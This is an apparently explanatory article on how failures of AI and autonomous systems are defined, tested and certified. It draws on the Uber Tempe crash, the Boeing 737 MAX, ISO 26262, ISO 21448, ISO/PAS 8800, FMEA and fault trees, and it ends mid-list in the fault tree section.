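# Standards for measuring, testing and certifying how AI and autonomous systems fail

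## What counts as a failure, and what do standards and certificates do?

Safety engineers work out how a product can fail, how often it will, and whether anyone is harmed when it does. They do this by analyzing the product, testing it, and studying accidents. Standards bodies publish agreed methods for this work, and regulators, or firms that manufacturers hire, check whether a product or company meets the standard. Makers of aircraft, cars, medical devices and weapons have worked this way for decades, mostly on machines that a person operates and whose parts wear out or break.

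Standards and certificates are harder to apply to autonomous systems. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. Developers build much of the software that does this with machine learning, training it on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation. Such software can cause an accident even when every part of the machine works.

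A self-driving car may fail to slow down for a woman crossing the road because its camera has broken. It may also fail because the camera works but the perception software, which interprets the picture, labels her as something other than a pedestrian. The danger to her is the same in both cases, but engineers have far more experience dealing with broken cameras.

### From fault to harm

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a paper with origins in a 1980 terminology committee. It defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or suspected cause of the error.

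In the car with the broken camera, the fault might be a damaged lens or a patch of dead pixels. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of sensor defects, covers both. A fault can lie dormant. Dead pixels in one corner of the image have no effect until the woman's image falls on them. The car's internal picture of the road then omits her, which is the error. The failure occurs when the car drives on.

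Many errors never become failures. If the camera software misses a pedestrian in one image, it may detect her in the next, the radar may pick her up, or she may be standing on the pavement, out of the car's path. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) applies the same distinction to neural networks, which perception software usually uses. It treats a missed detection or a wrong estimate of size as an error of the network, and an action by the whole car, such as braking for no reason, as a failure. Safety mechanisms elsewhere in the car are meant to keep the network's errors from causing failures.

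The chain also repeats at every level of the machine. A camera that stops delivering a usable image has failed, but its failure is a fault for the perception software that depends on it. So one investigator can call the event a fault and another can call it a failure, and both can be right, because they draw the boundary of "the system" in different places.

A *failure mode* is a distinct way of failing. The self-driving car can miss a pedestrian, detect her too late, or brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist. Avižienis and colleagues sort failure modes by whether the content or timing of the output is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users perceive it the same way, and how bad the consequences are. Signalling matters a great deal because the car has a chance to stop if a camera reports its own breakdown, but gets no warning if its perception software confidently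 labels a woman as a bicycle and the software's internal checks find nothing wrong.

*Harm* is the injury or damage itself. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as moving at speed towards a person with no plan to brake. On an empty road the same blindness hurts nobody. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) works through a pedestrian who is about to step out from between parked vehicles. Her presence alone does not make the scenario hazardous; the car's own behaviour does. The collision is then the "hazardous event". (Usage varies: in that paper the hazard is the potential injury to the pedestrian, and not a state of the car.)

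ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the writers of safety standards use, defines *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable (cited in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, 2026). Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a system can fail every day and still be safe if its failures do little damage. Fail-safe design relies on this by steering failures towards states in which harm is unlikely. The definition also requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable, which no test can determine.

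### When nothing is broken

The other car's camera works, and its software does what its developers built it to do, but the software is not good enough for this woman on this road. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats a textbook example in which detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because she moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data.

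Avižienis and colleagues would say that car has a fault, because their category includes mistakes in the design and even in the specification, the document that sets out what the system should do. They judge failure against the system's function, meaning what it is for, rather than the written description of that function. A product can therefore comply fully with its specification and still fail, and people may recognise this only afterwards, from the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that so wide a definition makes failures "subjective and disputable".

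The car industry defines failure more narrowly. In the definitions that Possenti and colleagues take from ISO 26262, the industry's standard on electrical and electronic malfunctions, a fault is an *abnormal* condition, and a failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour. Read strictly, this means the car with the working camera has no fault and has not failed. The industry calls the car's problem a *functional insufficiency*, which is a shortcoming of a system that works as designed. Possenti and colleagues admit to using "fault" loosely, for fog and rain as well as for broken parts, so readers have to check which sense an author intends. For people outside the car, the useful sense of "failure" is the wide one, which covers any event in which the system does not do what its users and surroundings need.

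In March 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo with an experimental driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, then a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out where she was going. It registered an emergency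 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB, however, named the human operator rather than the software as the probable cause. She was there to take over and was looking at her phone. The NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact. Perception was the failure if the system boundary includes only the software, but it was one of several faults, and a foreseeable one, if the boundary includes the whole test operation.

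*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 2,500 "disengagements", occasions on which automated driving ended and the human driver took over, from the reports that companies filed with California for 2021. Functional insufficiencies, where nothing had broken, caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. *The Safety Shell* (2023) gives the shares as 69% and 14%, but apparently from the same analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. The ratio is rough because the companies' reports varied in detail, and Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where a report clearly claimed one, which may have pushed the ratio up. The data also cover only test vehicles from 2021. Even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of two, functional insufficiencies would still account for most of the disengagements.

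Fu and colleagues also watched 32 road-test videos, a little over ten hours of footage, and noted 71 driving scenes with visible insufficiencies. They judged that 62 of these could have ended in a collision or a dangerous situation if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. The car did not warn its driver of an internal fault in any of the scenes.

### Two ways of checking

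*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specified system is what its intended use requires. NASA phrases the two checks as questions in its guidance for systems engineers: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

Uber's emergency braking software shows how verification and validation can give very different answers. The company worried about false alarms, so its engineers made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it braked. They also ruled out maximum braking when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it. In the Tempe crash, the car followed both rules. An engineer verifying the software against its design would have found it correct. Judging whether those rules were sensible for a car on a public road at night is a matter for validation.

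NASA lists four methods of verification: analysis with mathematical models, inspection, demonstration, and testing. Testing means using the product under controlled conditions to obtain detailed data, and *evaluation* means judging what those data imply for the product's intended use. Defence departments combine the two as "test and evaluation" and divide the work by stage. Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix problems while they can still change the design. Operational testing has typical users operate the finished system in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the developmental stage, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of systems that contain AI.

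Near the top of the guidebook's list of difficulties are requirements for autonomous behaviour, which are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. "Drive safely near pedestrians", for example, gives a verifier nothing to measure. An engineer can replace it with a testable requirement, such as "detect 99% of pedestrians at 50 metres in daylight". The hard part is then validation, which means deciding whether 99% is enough and whether the requirement should also cover dusk or skateboards. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of researchers and practitioners, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

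Both kinds of checking need a statement of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the system is designed for, which engineers call its *operational design domain*, or ODD. Uber's ODD covered routes that the company had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, on most roads other than highways and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. Operators could switch the software on only along mapped routes, but they had to monitor the weather themselves. On the night of the crash the car was within these limits, on a route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The limits did not exclude people crossing in the middle of a block, although the software could not handle them.

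### What a standard can fix

Fisher and colleagues describe standards as documents, usually produced by a panel of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance with rules. In 2020 they counted nearly 900 from one organisation for the car industry alone, and they noted that many existing standards are not used by any regulator. Standards differ in what they specify, and pedestrian detection can illustrate each kind.

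A *process* standard specifies how engineers must work on a product. For example, it requires them to list the hazards, trace each one to a requirement, and have a colleague from outside the team review the code. It does not limit how many pedestrians a self-driving car may fail to detect.

A *performance* standard requires a measurable result, such as a car stopping for a dummy of a given height at a given speed. Anyone with a test track can check whether the car meets it. But manufacturers know the test in advance, and a car that stops for the dummy may still not stop for a woman with a bicycle.

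A *measurement* standard sets the test method but no pass mark. It specifies how to build the dummy, where it starts moving, how many runs to make and how to calculate the detection rate. Without such a standard, one company's 99% detection rate can't be compared with another's.

A *management-system* standard applies to the company, not to any one car. The company must name the people responsible for safety, train its staff, audit itself, and have a process for acting on reports from the road. The NTSB found that Uber's test division lacked much of this in 2018. Standards often combine more than one of these kinds. Some regulators also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

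A handful of organisations write most of the relevant standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and SAE International began as the Society of Automotive Engineers. UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, is an American organisation with roots in fire insurance and product testing. CEN and CENELEC are the European standards committees. Employees of the companies that will later have to comply do much of the drafting, partly because they know the technology and partly because their employers pay for their time.

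Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A legislature or regulator can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a binding rule. The European Union usually keeps standards voluntary. Its laws set broad requirements, and the European Commission publishes a list of "harmonised" standards. Authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows one of these has met the requirements it covers, while a manufacturer who doesn't must show compliance some other way. Buyers also write standards into contracts. After an accident, a court may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

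### Who signs, and what they sign

*Conformity assessment* is the general term for showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard or rule. The procedures differ mainly in who signs the result. The wording below paraphrases what the signer typically asserts.

| Procedure | Who signs | What the signer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The manufacturer | Our product meets these requirements. |
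| Independent assessment | An outside expert or firm, often one the manufacturer pays | We examined this material, and these are our findings. |
| Third-party certification | A certification body | This product, process or organisation met this standard, within this scope, on this date. |
| Type approval | A government authority | This design meets the legal requirements, and the manufacturer may sell it. |

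Self-declaration can have legal consequences. In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles by labelling each one as conforming to the federal safety standards in force on the day it was made. A false statement exposes the company to penalties and recalls. In the European Union, an authority must approve the vehicle type before sale, based on documents and tests of sample vehicles, and the manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type.

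Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal assessment more than a scientific one, and the wording of certificates supports this, since none of the signers promises that the car will stop for a pedestrian in the road. What the certifier vouches for depends on the kind of standard. Under a process standard, it is that engineers followed the required steps. Under a management-system standard, it is that the company has the required procedures, and the certifier may never have looked at a car. Only a performance standard covers what the car does, and only in the conditions of the test. If no standard covers a function, there is nothing to certify. Federal guidance on automated vehicles had been through three versions by the time of the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found that it included no means of evaluating a driving system.

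A certificate can also go out of date. At NASA, an authority certifies a design for flight by auditing the evidence from verification and other work. It does this once, regardless of how many units are built, and separate acceptance tests check the workmanship of each unit. This suits hardware, where each unit should be a copy of the first. But a self-driving car can receive new perception software overnight, and its certificate then describes software the car no longer runs, unless the rules require the manufacturer to have the change assessed.

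## Why can software meet its standard and still be unsafe in use?

The main software safety standards are process standards because software fails differently from hardware. A relay or a sensor fails at random as it ages, so an engineer can test a thousand of them, count the breakdowns and estimate a rate. Software does not age. If a program mishandles some input, every copy will mishandle it every time, from the start. Engineers call such failures *systematic* and have no agreed way to calculate in advance how often a new program will produce them.

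### A failure rate for hardware, a way of working for software

IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant if the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how much risk the equipment must remove and give each safety function a *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For equipment that works continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Hardware engineers can calculate whether a design meets its target. For software, the standard instead has tables of recommended development techniques, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. The tables mark a few techniques "not recommended", including, from SIL 2 upwards, the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults.

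ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to cars. Engineers imagine a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). *Exposure*, from E1 to E4, is how often a car is in that situation. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be to avoid the harm. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table. When none of the ratings is zero, a sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum gets the label QM, for "quality management", meaning the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough.

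Suppose an automatic braking system slams on the brakes for no reason on a motorway, with a lorry close behind. People could die (S3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4), and the driver can do little about it (C3). The total is 10, so the function needs ASIL D. If the engineers instead decide that drivers could easily override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, controllability drops to C1, the total to 8 and the level to B. The malfunction is just as likely as before, and the level is lower only because of the engineers' judgement about what drivers will do.

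The standard sets a target for ASIL D hardware of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. For ASIL D software, it instead lists techniques. For handling errors, for example, it highly recommends that ASIL C and D software keep working in a reduced form, and that ASIL D software also have an independent parallel copy.

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect). Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. Much of the work goes into tracing requirements to code and tests, and into measuring how much of the code the tests run, known as structural coverage.

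*Tracing* links each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to lines of code and to tests. An auditor can also follow the links backwards from any line of code to find out why it is there.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a rule might push the nose down if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Level C requires tests that run every statement, so one test with all three conditions true is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the rule does not fire. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

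The rule could pass all four tests and still be dangerous, because none of them covers a broken sensor that reports a high nose when the aircraft is flying level. Developers would test for that only if a requirement mentioned it. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C share this limit. They make software more likely to meet its requirements, but they rely on an earlier hazard analysis to get those requirements right.

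### The Boeing 737 MAX

The rule about the nose is a simplified version of one on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle between the wings and the oncoming air passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

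The aircraft had two sensors for this angle. MCAS relied on one of them at a time, with no comparison between the two.

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did what Boeing had designed it to do in two fatal crashes, given the angle-of-attack readings it received. On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

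Boeing's engineers had assessed what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser to its limit. They rated the result "major" for normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel or the force on the control column, correct the trim immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

After the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains the calculation behind the assumption. FAA guidance for test pilots often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. In those four seconds, MCAS moves the stabiliser a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.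 But the panel found no study supporting those times, and a NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much longer ones, even for events the pilots were expecting.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the failed sensor. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared both crashes with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault and landed safely. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

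JATR found several points at which the certification process could have exposed the problem:

- Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and analysed its safety in that form. During flight testing it extended MCAS to low speeds, but the panel saw no documented safety analysis of the later versions. Boeing considered high speed the critical case.
- When a company modifies an approved aircraft, the review covers the changes and whatever the changes affect. The angle sensor was an old part that MCAS did not affect, so it fell outside the review, although MCAS depended on it.
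- Boeing's analysis of sensor failures looked at the worst combination, in which one sensor is lost and the other is wrong. That was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis, and it never examined a single wrong sensor.
- In a less common part of the flight range, Boeing rated the hazard "hazardous", which carried a limit of one in ten million. It reached this figure partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance of the aircraft being there at all, which left MCAS itself a limit of about one in ten thousand. The panel called this a non-standard use of the guidance.

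The description of MCAS was also spread across many documents. The FAA handed the safety documents it had first kept for itself to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Sources disagree about whether the MAX met the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional inquiry, called it "compliant and not safe", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* (2020), and both Boeing and the FAA had judged it compliant. But a fact sheet from DeFazio's own committee, the House Transportation Committee (2020), said that relying on one sensor breached an FAA requirement. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on modified aircraft, but it questioned how Boeing had applied several rules and found that the fragmented paperwork made it hard to tell whether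 Boeing had fully shown compliance. The MAX is therefore a less clear example of a compliant but unsafe product than DeFazio's phrase suggests. The assumptions about pilots support his point better, since Boeing took them from FAA guidance. JATR concluded more generally that meeting every applicable regulation and standard "does not necessarily ensure safety".

More careful coding would not have saved either of the Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed, because even flawless Level A software would have pushed the nose down. The crucial step came earlier, when an assumption about pilots lowered the severity rating. FAA rules forbid designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, but that ban doesn't cover failures rated "major". Under ISO 26262, confidence that drivers can control a failure can similarly lower a function's rating from ASIL D to ASIL B.

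### What machine learning breaks

MCAS had written requirements that somebody could have challenged. A neural network instead learns what a pedestrian looks like from labelled pictures. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how machine learning affects the first edition of the car safety standard. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each stage of the work against the stage before. A set of training pictures cannot serve as that specification, because it contains only a sample of what the car will meet. It is also unclear whether anyone could write a better one, because people seem to learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, and no list of rules captures them fully. Engineers can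 still write partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, and the software can discard any detection that breaks them.

Code coverage also stops being useful evidence when the software is a neural network. The program that runs the network repeats a few kinds of arithmetic over all the weights, so almost any picture will exercise nearly all of the code. A single daylight photograph could therefore give close to full statement coverage without testing how the network performs at dusk.

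An auditor can trace a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a dataset and then to a trained network, but cannot point to the weights that deal with people on skateboards. Retraining on slightly different data may also change the network's internal structure, so Salay and colleagues warned that developers would struggle to reuse earlier safety assessments.

Three researchers went through the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software components and judged that about 40% do not apply to machine learning. A ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no meaning for a neural network. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. Many still work as they are, including tests at the boundaries of the input range and tests that inject faults. The 40% figure depends on the researchers' judgement and gives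 a naming rule the same weight as a major test method, so it doesn't measure how much safety is lost. More worryingly, most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower ASILs, so the standard offers the least help where the risk is greatest.

Salay and colleagues assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside separate components, joined by ordinary code. They advised against "end-to-end" driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it leaves no components to inspect. Several companies, including Tesla and Wayve, have since adopted end-to-end designs.

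### ISO 21448 and the hazards nobody has listed

Standards bodies have responded mainly by writing new documents to supplement the old ones. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the functional insufficiencies that ISO 26262 leaves out, along with foreseeable misuse. It divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

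| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight, and the car stops. | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it. |
| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a costume that no one tested, and the car stops anyway. | Someone crosses in a way that no one thought of, and the car does not stop. |

Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it may drive, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazards by analysing the design for weaknesses and driving many miles on roads and in simulation. Each hazard they discover becomes a known one, which they can then deal with.

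Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe a hazard that ISO 26262 alone would miss. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Its perception software mistakes an ordinary road beside the motorway for the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving there, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the hazard is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the function is labelled QM and needs no special safety measures. ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this step, and requires further assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here. The example shows that a function labelled QM can still be hazardous, but not how large the hazard is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high.

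ISO 21448 has an obvious gap because unknown scenarios cannot be counted. A company has to decide when it has searched enough for them, and the standard lets it choose the criterion. The company may aim for a car that is at least as safe as an existing system or a competent human driver, that brings more safety benefit than new risk, or whose risk is reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The same car could meet one of these criteria and fail another.

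### ISO/PAS 8800 and a battery

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later convert into a full standard or withdraw. It adds a development cycle for a vehicle's AI components, to be used with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers cannot trace a safety requirement to particular weights, so they trace it to requirements on the data. They must also monitor the AI system in use and reapprove any modified version before release.

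Developers still have to supply the numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote a trial set of requirements for the software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, five a second adds up to 180,000 in ten hours. The 99% rule would then allow 1,800 errors, while the other rule allows one. They offer the list only as a proof of concept, but it shows how easily a requirement can look precise without settling how safe the system has to be.

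In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied the specification to a much simpler system, in which a neural network uses voltage, current and temperature to estimate how full an electric car's battery is. Nobody can measure this directly. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat, release gas into the cabin or catch fire.

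The team's main idea was to divide the system between two standards. The network falls under ISO/PAS 8800. A simple monitor without AI, which engineers can develop under ISO 26262 in the usual way, uses voltage and temperature to block the network's dangerous estimates. This lets ordinary code meet the strictest requirements, but only if the monitor can catch every dangerous error. If it misses some, the network has to meet part of the safety requirements itself.

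Skoglund and colleagues tested how the network responds to bad inputs by freezing single bits in the 64-bit numbers that represent each sensor reading and comparing the estimates with those from clean data. Some frozen bits threw the estimate far off. Faults in the voltage reading did the most damage and faults in temperature the least, even though one kind of fault distorted the temperature data more than the other two readings. An engineer who ranked the faults only by the size of the input error would therefore have misjudged which were most dangerous.

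The study shows a workable division of labour, but it does not show that the battery is safe. The team tested the network without the monitor and left the monitor's effectiveness for later work. The data covered only discharging, although overfilling happens during charging. Frozen bits are also a classic hardware fault, so the experiment did not address the problem peculiar to machine learning, that a network can get clean data and still give the wrong answer.

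Batteries also suit this approach unusually well, since a simple monitor can check their voltage and temperature against physical limits. No comparably simple check exists for whether a network has missed a pedestrian, because the monitor would have to recognise pedestrians too.

### Outside the car industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. It is a technical report that contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify what is missing and find methods to make up for it. No such methods are known for Class III. The report also classifies uses of AI, from making decisions inside a safety function to uses that cannot affect safety. It does not specify how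 much evidence a Class II system needs. A three-part follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements but was still in preparation in 2025.

In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It too was still a draft in 2025. The first version focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, and leaves out systems that keep learning in flight. Even with frozen models, someone still has to foresee the situations that the requirements and data should cover, which is the difficulty the 737 MAX exposed.

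### Extend the old standards or start again?

Some researchers think the older standards can be adapted to machine learning. Salay and colleagues proposed rewriting the list of techniques in terms of their purpose. For example, the standard could require "accepted clarity increasing" methods instead of a specific rule about variable names. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 for neural networks trained on labelled examples and added new requirements to fill gaps.

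ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's reactions, which makes little sense in a car without a driver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose adding measures of how reliably the car can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe stop in time, and of how well people nearby can anticipate what it will do. They also compare the backup the car is designed to provide with what it can achieve in a particular place, such as a road with a blocked shoulder. This would replace an assumption about a person with something engineers can test, but the thresholds for each class still need to be set for each type of vehicle and road.

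The argument against extending ISO 26262 to neural networks is that if nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, a process that checks software against its specification has nothing to check the network against, and rewording the techniques will not fix that. ISO/PAS 8800 partly reflects this argument by moving the trained model out of ISO 26262 and into a separate process. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, goes further and requires the developer to provide a safety case for the whole system instead of following a prescribed list of techniques.

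Extension looks reasonable for everything around the network, including the hardware, the ordinary code, and monitors like the one on the battery. The disagreement matters most for perception, where no simple monitor is available. Careful development may well improve a perception network, but no one has shown that following a given process keeps its error rate below a given figure. Developers therefore have to measure that rate on data representative of the roads where the car will drive.

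## How do engineers look for failure modes in advance?

Before testing, engineers try to list the ways a system could fail. Developers can measure how often a car fails to detect people on skateboards, for example, only if somebody has thought of skateboards. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of the system and traces what happens when they fail. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and traces its possible causes. A newer method, STPA, starts from the commands that control the system.

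A simplified self-driving car can illustrate these methods. Its *perception channel* uses a camera and a neural network to find pedestrians. A separate *checker* uses radar and ordinary code to look for anything solid in the car's path. The driving software brakes if either detects something. The checker doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, but radar also reflects off harmless objects such as drinks cans, so its designers made it ignore weak echoes.

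### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, engineers write down what each part of the system does, how it could fail, why it might fail, and what would happen if it did. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) sets out these steps for machine learning developers.

Engineers then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, and *occurrence* is how likely the cause is. *Detection* is how likely existing tests and monitors are to miss the problem, so a 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*, or RPN, which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

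Two rows for the perception channel, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses a pedestrian in the road. | The car may hit her. | The training data contain few pedestrians at night. | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The network reports a pedestrian who isn't there, in slow traffic. | The car brakes and jolts its passengers. | Shop windows reflect people on the pavement. | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

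An engineer who starts with the highest product of the scores will deal with the jolt before the collision. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 9 isn't three times as bad as a severity of 3, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

In a starker example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure mode scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance. Engineers knew about this problem and had a rule that any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its RPN. The rule would cover the missed pedestrian in the table, but not a failure with a severity of 8 and the same occurrence and detection scores, which has an RPN of only 48.

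In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. Engineers look up the three scores in a table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard for the car industry, also introduced this approach.

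Changing how engineers combine the scores does not make the scores more reliable. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues carried out an FMEA of a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They scored 21 failure modes on five-point scales. One of these, an attacker impersonating a sensor, got the maximum severity but an RPN of 15, the lowest on the list and below that of a broken warning display. They acknowledged that this was misleading. They also defined the detection scale in one direction and used it in the other, which is an easy mistake to make.

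FMEA can be used on machine learning. Salay and colleagues point out that a network can have unusual faults, such as gaps in its training data, but fails like most other software, by giving a wrong output for some input. That is why the two rows above look ordinary. The occurrence score is harder to fill in, because how often the network misses pedestrians depends on who is crossing and in what light. Engineers cannot justify a score of 2 without testing the network.

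Engineers using FMEA also consider failures one at a time. In the small system, a pedestrian the network misses is in danger only if the checker misses her too. Engineers need another method to analyse such combined failures.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, recount. The analyst starts with an accident or failure and works out which events could cause it, then what could cause those events, and so on. Each step joins the causes with "and" or "or". For the small system, a simple tree looks like this:

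- The car does not brake for a pedestrian, because **both** of these happen:
  - The perception channel misses her, because **either**:
    - the camera fails, or
    - the network does not recognise her.
  - The checker misses her, because **either**:
    - the radar fails, or
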